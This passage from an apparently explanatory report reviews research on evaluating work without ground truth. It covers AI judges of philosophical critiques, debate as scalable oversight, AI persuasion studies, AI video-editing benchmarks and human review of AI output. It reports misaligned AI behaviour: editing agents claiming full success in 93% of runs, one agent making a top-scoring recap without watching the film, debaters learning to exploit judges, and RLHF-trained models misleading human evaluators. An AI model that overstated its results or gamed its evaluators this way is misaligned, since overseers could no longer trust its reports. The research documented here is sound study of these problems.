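| C, B, A | All three | 1.6 / 3 = 0.53 |

Mixing up A and B adds little to a judge's error, which is reasonable because a difference of 0.1 may be noise in the expert's scores. But low error, like high agreement, doesn't show that a judge can find the best of several strong objections.

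On 856 pairs of critiques, GPT-5 had the lowest error, at 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. These three scores are too close to rank with confidence. Random guessing, which gets half of the comparisons wrong on average, scored 0.173, so GPT-5 got about 23% of them wrong, counting large differences more heavily. GPT-3.5, at 0.158, was hardly better than guessing. Within each company, newer and larger models generally did better.

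Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, did not usually help. Of ten models tested with and without it, some improved slightly and others got worse. Claude Sonnet 4's error rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where they can check answers, and that it doesn't carry over well to other tasks. The prompt asked every model to think step by step in both cases, so the comparison shows only that extended reasoning added little beyond that.

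*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports better results from a more recent, small test, in which Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 when it wrote out its reasoning and 0.065 when it gave only a number. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 0.080 because the test used a different selection of critiques, but they suggest that some written reasoning now helps a strong model.

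The same work trained a smaller open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on a few hundred expert ratings. Among critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or below, the model initially gave at least 0.9 to 29% of those written by models but only 10% of those written by people. After training, it gave none of them such a high score. Fluent, confident writing may have misled the untrained model, but some of the difference may exist because the dataset's creators had chosen model-written critiques partly because they confused other automated judges. The training still helped when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had learned more than particular phrases.

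Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) reported in August, in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, that the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is now 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. Expert ratings are noisy, so the best achievable score is probably about 85. The best models were well below that in August, but Cooper and colleagues loosely expect them to approach it within about a year. Claude Opus 5 led their wider index with 73.6, but that figure also includes tests of consistency and decision theory.

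Cooper and colleagues also describe a method the philosopher could borrow. They give a judge the rubric and a few rated critiques of a position, then ask it to rate a new critique of the same position. This produces fairly accurate ratings, so she could grade three objections carefully and have a model rate the rest using those three as examples.

### Letting two systems argue it out

Someone who can't find the flaw in an argument may recognize it when an opponent points it out. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using this ability to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. If refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly, a system trained to win these debates should learn to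 tell the truth.

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Khan and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models then helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the debaters had no extra information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This difference seems plausible, because debaters with a hidden text can give the judge new facts as well as arguments.

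Debate has since helped people judge some contested factual claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while advice from a single AI system arguing for one side lowered it by 1.3%. Model judges that imitated particular kinds of people were 78.5% accurate with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

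Carro and colleagues obtained nearly the opposite result for model judges. Their experiments with 507 people used true and false claims about little-known developments in science and technology. One pair, for example, concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one claim in three short turns. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people who started with the right and the wrong general belief about a topic.

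Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who had a single adviser instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. But the debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was still not far above chance. Combining several people's votes after the debate worked better, and weighting the votes by confidence brought accuracy to 65.3%, but discussion among the judges did not help.

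Some model judges did better after reading the debates, and others did worse. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In panels of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often.

Debate is most likely to help when the dispute comes down to something the judge can check. In the Aunt Dahlia case, an opponent could ask whether someone who denies all moral obligations could accept premise 1. The judge can answer that without knowing the literature, and the answer defeats the critique. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two advisers work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points the judge can verify. This raised judges' accuracy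 by 12.9% on average.

Debate rewards persuasion when the judge can't check the disputed point, or when the judge has a bias that a debater can exploit. A false argument may also be so long and tangled that even an honest opponent can't find the faulty step. Cooper and colleagues think this problem may be worse in philosophy than elsewhere, which is partly why they included clarity in their rubric.

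Training systems on debates could strengthen either tendency. In one experiment that Carro and colleagues cite, training with a weaker model as judge raised accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found less of this kind of exploitation in debate training than in ordinary training on an AI model's feedback.

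The studies that measure judges' accuracy use questions with known answers, so they can't show that debate would lead the philosopher to the best objection. Debate would still give her the case against each objection as well as the case for it. If she only asks a chatbot why its objection succeeds, she is like the people with a single adviser, whose accuracy didn't improve.

### Why a convincing argument may not be a good one

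*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of how persuasive AI systems have become. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know which they were talking to.

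The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see the responses it would have generated in their place. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.1 points more than they did.

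The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed. The human debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the unrestricted AI averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Both findings are consistent with claims making messages more persuasive, but they don't prove it, because the correlation rests on 13 averages and the restriction also changed length and speed.

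People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. This doesn't mean that the AI systems persuaded people of falsehoods. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

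The AI was also better at changing behaviour. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. But in a follow-up to the opinion experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

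Knowing more about the issue gave participants limited protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among those who knew more, compared with 7.0 points among those who knew less. An expert judging arguments in her own field should still be harder to mislead than these participants, who were members of the public discussing policy with strangers.

People's confidence is a slightly better guide to their accuracy after they hear both sides. In the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who reported at least 75% confidence afterwards were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants.

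If a chatbot defends one objection with 300 words and a dozen factual claims, and a colleague defends another in two sentences, the philosopher will probably find the chatbot's objection more convincing than she should. She could reduce this effect by having both cut to the same length, then checking which premise each one attacks and whether that premise could survive. Shortening them won't be enough alone, since the failed critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument was only two sentences long and Opus 4 still gave it 0.9.

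## Who can say which cut of the footage is better?

Two competent cuts of the same interview can give opposite impressions of the person on screen. Software can check many things about each cut, but the choice between them depends on the scene's purpose and, in a documentary, on what the speaker meant. A philosopher can ask which premise an objection attacks, but a film scene has no premises, and even professional editors often disagree about individual cuts.

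An editor decides which take to use, where each shot starts and ends, what to leave out, and what order to put the rest in. Walter Murch, who won an Academy Award for editing *The English Patient*, told Boris FX, a software company, that he prefers the word "montage" to "editing" because montage means building, while "editing" implies that the film already exists and only needs cutting down.

### Murch's six criteria

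In his book *In the Blink of an Eye*, Murch ranks six things that a good cut should do. No Film School, a filmmaking site, lists his weights:

| Criterion | Weight | What the editor asks about the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 51% | Does it make viewers feel what they should feel at this point? |
| Story | 23% | Does it help them understand what is happening and why? |
| Rhythm | 10% | Does it come at the right moment? |
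| Eye-trace | 7% | What will they see in the part of the frame where they are already looking? |
| Two-dimensional plane | 5% | Do two people in conversation seem to look at each other? |
| Three-dimensional space | 4% | Do people stay where they should be in the room? |

According to *Murch's Rule of Six*, a University of Texas course page, an editor who can't satisfy all six criteria for a cut should give up the lowest-ranked ones first. Emotion counts for 51 points out of 100, more than the other five criteria combined. These scores reflect one editor's priorities rather than any measurement. In a 2016 interview with Web of Stories, Murch called the idea of a perfect cut "dangerous territory".

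He also told Web of Stories that the more important a criterion is, the harder it is to quantify and therefore to teach. It is easy to teach that if an actor has taken ten steps in the wide shot, the close-up should start on the tenth, but emotion is much harder to teach because it is so subjective. New film-makers therefore tend to work from the bottom of the list upwards and assume that the emotion will follow. If Murch is right, software could most easily check the criteria that matter least.

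*Timeline-Bench* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026) used many such checks to test AI agents on 56 real editing jobs. Programs check that the video has the right length and format. They reject it if more than half of it is silent, the picture is frozen for more than 60% of it, or it repeats more than a second of footage. Other programs read the on-screen text, transcribe the speech to find a required line, and compare the edit with the source footage to identify the clips used. Software can also measure loudness, find black frames and check whether captions match the speech.

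### A seven-second silence

Suppose a documentary maker asks a railway engineer whether he knew that a train's brakes were faulty. The engineer looks down for seven seconds and says "No." One cut keeps the silence and the other removes it. The first cut would fail the checks that Gupta and colleagues used, which allow no silence longer than five seconds. That limit was reasonable for their 56 jobs, since a professional edit of each one passed it, but it doesn't help decide which of these two cuts is better.

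With the silence, the engineer seems to be struggling with something, and many viewers will suspect guilt. Without it, he gives a quick, confident denial. Which impression is more accurate depends on what he was doing during those seven seconds:

| Reason for the silence | If the editor keeps it | If the editor removes it |
|---|---|---|
| He was thinking of a colleague who died | Viewers see his grief but may take it for guilt | He seems unmoved |
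| He was deciding how much to admit | Viewers see his reluctance | Viewers don't see his reluctance |
| He was waiting for an aeroplane to pass | He seems reluctant when he wasn't | Viewers get a fairer impression of his answer |

The purpose of the scene matters as well. If he was grieving, the silence may be the best part of a scene about what the accident did to the staff, but it may only slow down a scene explaining how the brakes failed. If he was waiting for an aeroplane, it is hard to think of a documentary purpose that would justify keeping the silence. In a drama, an actor plays the engineer, so the editor misrepresents no real speaker and can choose whichever cut suits the scene.

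Once the documentary maker has decided, she can put "keep the pause before 'No'" in her instructions, and a program can check that the pause is there.

*MEDit-Bench* (Ogata, Pang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much purpose changes an edit. The researchers took 60 videos, wrote three messages for each, such as "The revenge of the white rabbit", and had three editors cut the video to convey each message. Different editors working on the same message had an average overlap of 0.42, where 1 means identical selections. When the same editor worked on different messages, the overlap was only 0.15. The difference may be smaller in ordinary work, because the researchers wrote the messages to produce different edits and told the editors to ignore the sound. The overlap of 0.42 also means that editors with the same purpose made many different choices.

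In its edit of the rabbit's revenge, Gemini 3 Pro left out most of the bullying that explained the revenge and went almost straight to it. Three viewers gave this edit 4.00 out of 5 for smooth transitions, compared with 3.33 for a human edit, but only 1.67 for shot order, compared with 4.33. Ogata and colleagues chose this example because the gap was unusually large. The model joined the shots well but failed at the story, which Murch ranks much higher.

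### Forty minutes to see twenty cuts

People have to watch a cut at normal speed to judge its rhythm and can't skim it as they might a written objection. Watching twenty two-minute cuts once takes 40 minutes. Comparing every pair would take 190 four-minute comparisons, or nearly 13 hours. A knockout tournament would take only 19 comparisons, or about 76 minutes, but one poor decision could eliminate the best cut early.

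Gupta and colleagues required reviewers to play both videos to the end, with sound, before answering, and collected 2,589 judgments this way. If each video lasted about a minute, which is close to the median, the viewing alone took about 86 hours.

Finding out what an editor left out can take much longer than watching the cut. A viewer can see that a cut is dull, but not that the speaker took back his main claim ten minutes later. One job in *Timeline-Bench* was to make a 60-second commercial from about four hours of footage, so a reviewer checking for omissions would have to watch about 240 times as much material as the finished video. The reviewer would only have to do this once, however many cuts were made from the footage. Reading a transcript would be quicker and reveal the retraction, but it might not explain the seven-second silence.

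In *AgenticVBench*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that made a 60-second narrated recap of a short comedy, *Knead*, without looking at a single frame of it. The agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the narration from the client's brief and took four clips at fixed times. The recap cost about 20 cents to make and received the highest score of any agent's attempt in that part of the test. Someone who watched only the recap might not have guessed that the agent had never seen the film.

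### How well AI agents edit

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 agents, each a model combined with software that lets it run commands or operate an editing program. The agents received the footage mainly as still frames, and its sound as transcripts and sound-level measurements. Forty-three video editors compared the agents' edits with professional ones, without knowing which was which. They preferred the professional edit in 83.5% of judgments and the agent's in 11.1%, and had no meaningful preference in the rest. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra with 1,909 words of general editing advice, won or tied 24.4% of the time.

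Most of the unsuccessful edits passed every check of format, content and instructions, and failed only on quality. When editors explained why they preferred the professional version, they named a strength of that version in 95% of their notes and a problem with the agent's in only 44%. A list of the agent's faults would therefore miss much of the difference between the two versions. The agents changed shots 72% as often as the professionals.

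Nearly all the agents that worked by running commands checked their own videos, but they did so much as Murch says beginners do. Only 5.5% of the problems agents reported after a check concerned pacing, story or choice of shots, compared with 66% of the editors' notes. The agents claimed full success in their final messages in 93% of runs, so those messages would give a documentary maker almost no help in choosing a cut.

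The agents did best on narrative scenes. One editor preferred an agent's version because it "gets into the heist story more directly". Each agent had only one attempt at each job, and a person choosing among several attempts might have found something better. But on 35 of the 56 jobs, no agent succeeded. If each agent's successes had fallen on random jobs, there would have been only about five such jobs, so asking for more cuts may not help much with the hard ones.

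The study is a start-up's preprint, and 31 of the 43 editors had three years of experience or less. Other comparisons had similar results, at least on craft. In *AgenticVBench*, the best agent scored 0.30 on turning long videos into short ones, while film students scored 0.95. In *Prompt-Driven Agentic Video Editing System* (2025), raters scored four AI-made film recaps far below eight human-made ones for professional editing, but found them about as watchable.

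### Whether model judges agree with editors

Gupta and colleagues also had three models score every edit. Gemini 3.8 Flash received the videos with sound, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 received one frame per second and a few measurements, such as loudness and the number of cuts per minute. As a panel, the models ranked the 16 agents almost as the editors did, with a correlation of 0.93. On single edits, however, their agreement with the editors' majority was weak, with a kappa of 0.15. This was about the same as one editor's agreement with the majority of the others, which was 0.14.

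The editors largely agreed that the professional edits were better, but the low kappa means that they hardly agreed on which of the agents' edits were exceptions. *Spoiler Alert* (2026), a study of story endings, sensibly treats a judge's low kappa as evidence of a weakness in the judge only where people agree well with one another. By that rule, a kappa of 0.15 doesn't show that the panel is worse than an editor. But it is still too low for the panel to help the documentary maker choose among her five cuts, which may be even closer in quality than an agent's edit and a professional's.

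The panel also scored the agents' edits too high. To match the editors' preferences, Gupta and colleagues had to require an agent's edit to outscore the professional one, by about two points out of ten for one group of short vertical videos. Someone who used the same judges without correcting their scores against editors' votes would accept too many of the agents' edits.

The Gemini judge that Ogata and colleagues used did worse. It chose the human edit 55.6% of the time when that edit came first, but only 20.2% when it came second. Averaged over both orders, it chose the AI's edits 62.1% of the time, while human viewers preferred the human ones 56.7% of the time. The viewers' figure isn't entirely reliable either, since the human edit was apparently always labelled "Video A".

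In *AVENUE* (2026), a video judge came closer to matching people, agreeing with them on 67.0% of pairs, while they agreed with one another on 71.1%. *AgenticVBench* reports agreement of 96% to 98% on its subjective criteria, but its creators had rewritten or removed any criterion that required choosing between two plausible edits by taste, which is the kind of choice the documentary maker has to make.

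### When trained and ordinary readers disagree

Studies of creative writing compare experts with the public more clearly. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Then 28 people from leading postgraduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which were which.

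When the models worked only from instructions and examples, trained and general readers disagreed about which passages were better written. Based on the reported odds, trained readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. Trained readers tended to reject passages that AI-detection software could recognize, partly because of their clichés, while general readers didn't mind them.

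The researchers then trained a model further on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author. Trained readers now chose the AI passage for quality about 58% of the time, and general readers about 70%. The trained readers had written the human passages, though nobody judged their own, so one might expect them to favour human work. Their change of mind suggests their earlier verdicts reflected the writing and not just a dislike of AI. The models date from 2024, and the passages were too short to show whether the quality would last through a novel.

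Trained readers also agreed with one another much more than general readers did. For the first set of passages, their kappa on writing quality was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers. This may mean that training helps people see the same qualities, but it may also mean that people from similar programmes learn similar tastes. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected general readers to agree less because their tastes are more varied.

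### Whose preference should count

The argument for letting audiences judge is that films are made for them. Murch's most important criteria concern what viewers feel and understand, so an editor who applies them is partly predicting how an audience will react. If test viewers miss the point of a scene, that is better evidence of whether it is clear than the editor's confidence. Viewers are less useful for working out how to fix the scene, because they haven't seen the other takes. They may also enjoy a cliché the first time but be tired of it by the tenth film, which an editor might have predicted.

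Finding out which cut an audience prefers can also take a lot of viewing. If 57% of viewers prefer one cut, it takes about 200 viewers to distinguish that preference reliably from an even split. If each of them watches two four-minute cuts, the total viewing time is almost 27 hours. A film-maker might run such a test for a trailer but is unlikely to run one for every scene.

For an advert or a comedy, it seems right to give the audience's reaction the most weight and to use editors to find and fix the problems. A film-maker who wants to challenge viewers can reasonably accept that many will dislike the result.

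A cut should also be fair to the person interviewed, and its popularity doesn't show whether it is. If the engineer was only waiting for an aeroplane to pass, viewers may still prefer the cut with the silence because it is more dramatic, and so may an expert editor who has seen only the two cuts. To find out that it misrepresents him, somebody has to check the original recording or ask a person who was there.

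## Do human reviewers improve what the system produced?

When a tool cannot check its own work, the usual safeguard is human review before anyone relies on the result. This helps only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce. People generally do better with AI than without it, but in many experiments a strong AI system did better alone than with a person's help.

Let *w* be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that a reviewer puts right, and *s* the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review then changes the share of right outputs by

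*wc* − (1 − *w*)*s*.

If half of the outputs are wrong, a reviewer who corrects 30% of the wrong ones and spoils 10% of the right ones raises accuracy by 10 percentage points. If only one output in ten is wrong, the same reviewer lowers accuracy by 6 points. Review can therefore become harmful as the system improves, even if the reviewer doesn't get worse.

### Five hundred professionals and thirteen models

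In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave short professional tasks to over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They worked with one of 13 chatbots or with none, assigned at random. Most came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Screening removed about 90% of applicants, and over 79% of those who remained had at least three years' experience. Participants earned $15 per task, plus another $15 if their work scored at least 5 out of 7. The graders had worked in the same field for more than five years.

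Five of the nine tasks needed only analysis and writing. In one, an online grocer has tested a new checkout page. Of 1,000 customers who saw it, 14.2% bought something, compared with 12.5% of 1,000 who saw the old page. The analyst has to write a memo recommending which page to use. A good memo would point out that even if the pages were equally effective, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time.

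Merali also had the graders score answers that the models wrote alone. On the five tasks, the results were:

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 | Change with ten times more training compute |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 3.52 | Not applicable |
| People with AI | 4.34 | −0.03 |
| AI alone | About 3.3 to 3.7 for weak models, over 6 for the strongest | +0.51 |

Models trained with more computation, a rough measure of capability, wrote better answers on their own, but people scored about 4.3 whichever model they used. Merali concludes that people improved weak drafts and made strong ones worse, because they can only improve work that is not much better than their own.

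### Did people spoil good drafts?

The experiment compares answers that models wrote alone with separate answers that people submitted, so it doesn't show anyone turning a memo worth 6 into one worth 4. A participant with a strong model may never have seen a draft worth 6. They may have asked it a narrower question, used it for one paragraph, or written most of the memo themselves. On average, participants rated their use of the chatbot at 3.59 out of 5. Participants who never got a good draft need help using the tool, while any who got one and made it worse have a problem of judgment. One task asked managers to correct a junior analyst's faulty report, but it required outside documents and was not among the five.

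Pay is another possible explanation. Participants received the basic $15 for any grade of 2 or above, so they gained by finishing quickly, and each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. Some may have used the better models to save time instead of to improve their work. Nobody earned more for a 6 than for a 5, but this may matter less, because the average was below 5 and submitting the strongest model's answer unchanged would usually have earned the bonus.

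The flat result is also uncertain. It comes from 167 graded answers and has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.33 to +0.27, so people may have kept about half of the improvement that the models showed alone, or none of it. The AI-alone averages come from 109 answers by 11 models, about ten each, so the average for any one model could easily be off by half a point or more. When measured against release date instead of compute, grades on these tasks rose by about 0.38 points a year. However, that calculation treats people without AI as having a model from month zero, so some of the rise comes from having a chatbot at all.

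The study relies on the judgment of expert graders to show that other people's judgment failed. The strongest models deserved less than 6 if the graders were too impressed by fluent writing. If the graders were right, experienced professionals can recognize a good memo when they have a rubric and no deadline of their own. Nearly half of the participants also had five or more years' experience, so they may have differed from the graders more in their task than in their knowledge.

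Merali's results are good evidence that people given a strong chatbot can still produce worse work than the chatbot is capable of. They are much weaker evidence about expert review, because the participants were not selected for their ability to review and did not receive a finished draft to accept or reject.

### Why checking is harder than it looks

An analyst who writes the checkout memo herself might calculate a margin of error for each page and see that the two ranges overlap. If she instead reads in a finished memo that the new page raised purchases by 14%, she may notice nothing wrong. The figure is correct, since 14.2 is nearly 14% more than 12.5. To catch the mistake, she has to notice that the margins of error are missing.

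A reviewer has no obvious point at which to stop, because she can always check one more figure, whereas the writer of a memo is roughly finished when it covers everything it should. If she finds no mistake in ten minutes, there may be none, or she may have looked in the wrong places. An approval without comments in code review is ambiguous in the same way.

Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when the output is well written. Fahn and Li, in an article about AI in organizations, point out that length, polish and coherence used to be rough signs of effort, but that AI has made them unreliable. Their example is Deloitte Australia's 237-page report for the Australian government, which cited papers that did not exist. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. Anyone could have caught those errors by looking up the references, so probably nobody did.

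### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's advice without checking it independently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, which attributed the tendency to how people divide their attention. People skip the check most often when they have a lot else to think about. The bias also occurs with software other than language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of software that had wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat from heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

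Some of the most detailed recent evidence comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 physicians working in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with the sources it cited. They judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. From the counts that the study reports, one can work out what happened in all 736 decisions:

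| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | | 736 | 608 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians ended up right in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, and wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. In the formula above, *c* was about 34% and *s* about 10%. At those rates, review raises accuracy only if the system is wrong more than about 24% of the time, and CORA was wrong 12.5% of the time.

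Most of the loss came from physicians trusting CORA too little. In 61 cases, physicians who had started with a wrong answer did not adopt CORA's right one. In only 17 cases did they give up a right answer when CORA was wrong. However, these counts give every mistake equal weight, and one kind may harm a patient more than another.

CORA's citations seem to have mattered a great deal. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA in its sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported it. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have found a source supportive because CORA had already persuaded them. Chanda and colleagues do not regard the overall pattern as indiscriminate deference, since physicians who had been right resisted CORA's wrong advice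 in about 65% of cases.

The questions also came from published tests. On open-ended questions about newly published cases, CORA running on a Llama 4 model was right only 62.2% of the time. If physicians had corrected its wrong answers and changed its right answers to wrong ones at the same rates on these questions, their review would have raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

Training reviewers about AI may not be enough to keep its errors from misleading them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI-assisted diagnosis, describes a trial in which physicians who had received such training were still misled by a model's errors. It also cites an experiment in which people reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But Sánchez warns that the evidence of harm comes from single or weakly designed studies, so nobody knows how large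 or lasting the effect is.

In a trial in ordinary practice, physicians apparently did not copy a chatbot's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians whose patients had used a chatbot beforehand with notes from consultations without it. A classifier could hardly tell them apart, and the physicians' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. But the notes may have been similar because the physicians paid the chatbot little attention, and they don't show what would have happened if it had made a serious mistake.

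### Answers trained to win approval

Reviewers may also have a harder job because developers often train systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model to steer them towards answers that people are likely to approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training made wrong answers more convincing. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

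| Task and training reward | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | False acceptance, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on similar questions | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' real accuracy. The students spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model, 558 seconds against 540, and still made more mistakes. These programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them.

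In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in how the models had been trained. The software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. When they repeated the training with full passages, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward by giving worse answers.

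The replication covered only one of the three set-ups and left out the human judges. The original result therefore still shows that people can become worse at judging a model after it has been trained in this faulty way, but it is weak evidence of how often normal training has that effect. In the reading task, the judges also had only three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which few people can read in that time.

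### When an algorithm has already checked

Fahn and Li claim that people scrutinize work less when an algorithm has checked it first. They attribute this to research on "algorithm-assisted evaluation" but do not name a study. *Black Box Warning* quotes an older argument by Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. This supports the general idea, but only indirectly, because a cue that recommends an answer differs from a notice that work has passed a check. The experiment with CORA is also indirect. The claim is plausible but unproven until someone points to a test that gives two groups the same outputs, tells only one group that an algorithm approved them, and compares how many errors each group finds.

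Even if reviewers catch a smaller share of errors after an algorithm has filtered the outputs, the final result may still be better. Suppose 20 of 100 summaries are bad and a reviewer catches 60% of the bad ones, so eight get through. If an algorithm first removes half of the bad summaries, ten remain. Four of those get through if the reviewer is as effective as before, and seven if she is half as effective. The algorithm lets more bad summaries through only if she catches less than 20% of the remaining ten.

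Reviewers are partly right to check less when fewer mistakes are left, but they may overestimate the algorithm. The algorithm may also remove only the obvious errors. The remaining errors would then be harder to find, so a reviewer could catch a smaller share of them while being just as careful.

### Hundreds of experiments

The results from Merali and from the dermatology study fit a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in *Hedges' g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. The loss appeared in tasks that involved choosing among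 fixed options. In tasks that involved creating something, the combination did slightly better, though that gain could have been due to chance.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, describes a self-updating analysis restricted to generative AI. As of October 2026, it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, close to the earlier figure. Only 171 of the results also included the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so some errors are likely. The newest models are probably underrepresented because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers.

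"The better of the two" is a demanding standard for a team. In a small experiment, whichever side did better was often lucky, which makes the team look worse. An organization also has to decide whom to rely on before it knows who would have done better. These factors probably explain some of the loss, but it is hard to see how they could explain the large losses in experiments where the AI was clearly stronger.

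In a 2024 trial, 50 physicians worked through written medical cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. But the trial did not show that physicians with AI did better than the AI alone.

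In a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, readers supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two people read each scan without AI. The readers' workload also fell by 44%. This is strong evidence from real patients for giving readers AI. But no group in the trial had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial can't show how much the readers added.

### Reviewers who know something the system doesn't

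In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that who was better at the task made a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
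|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
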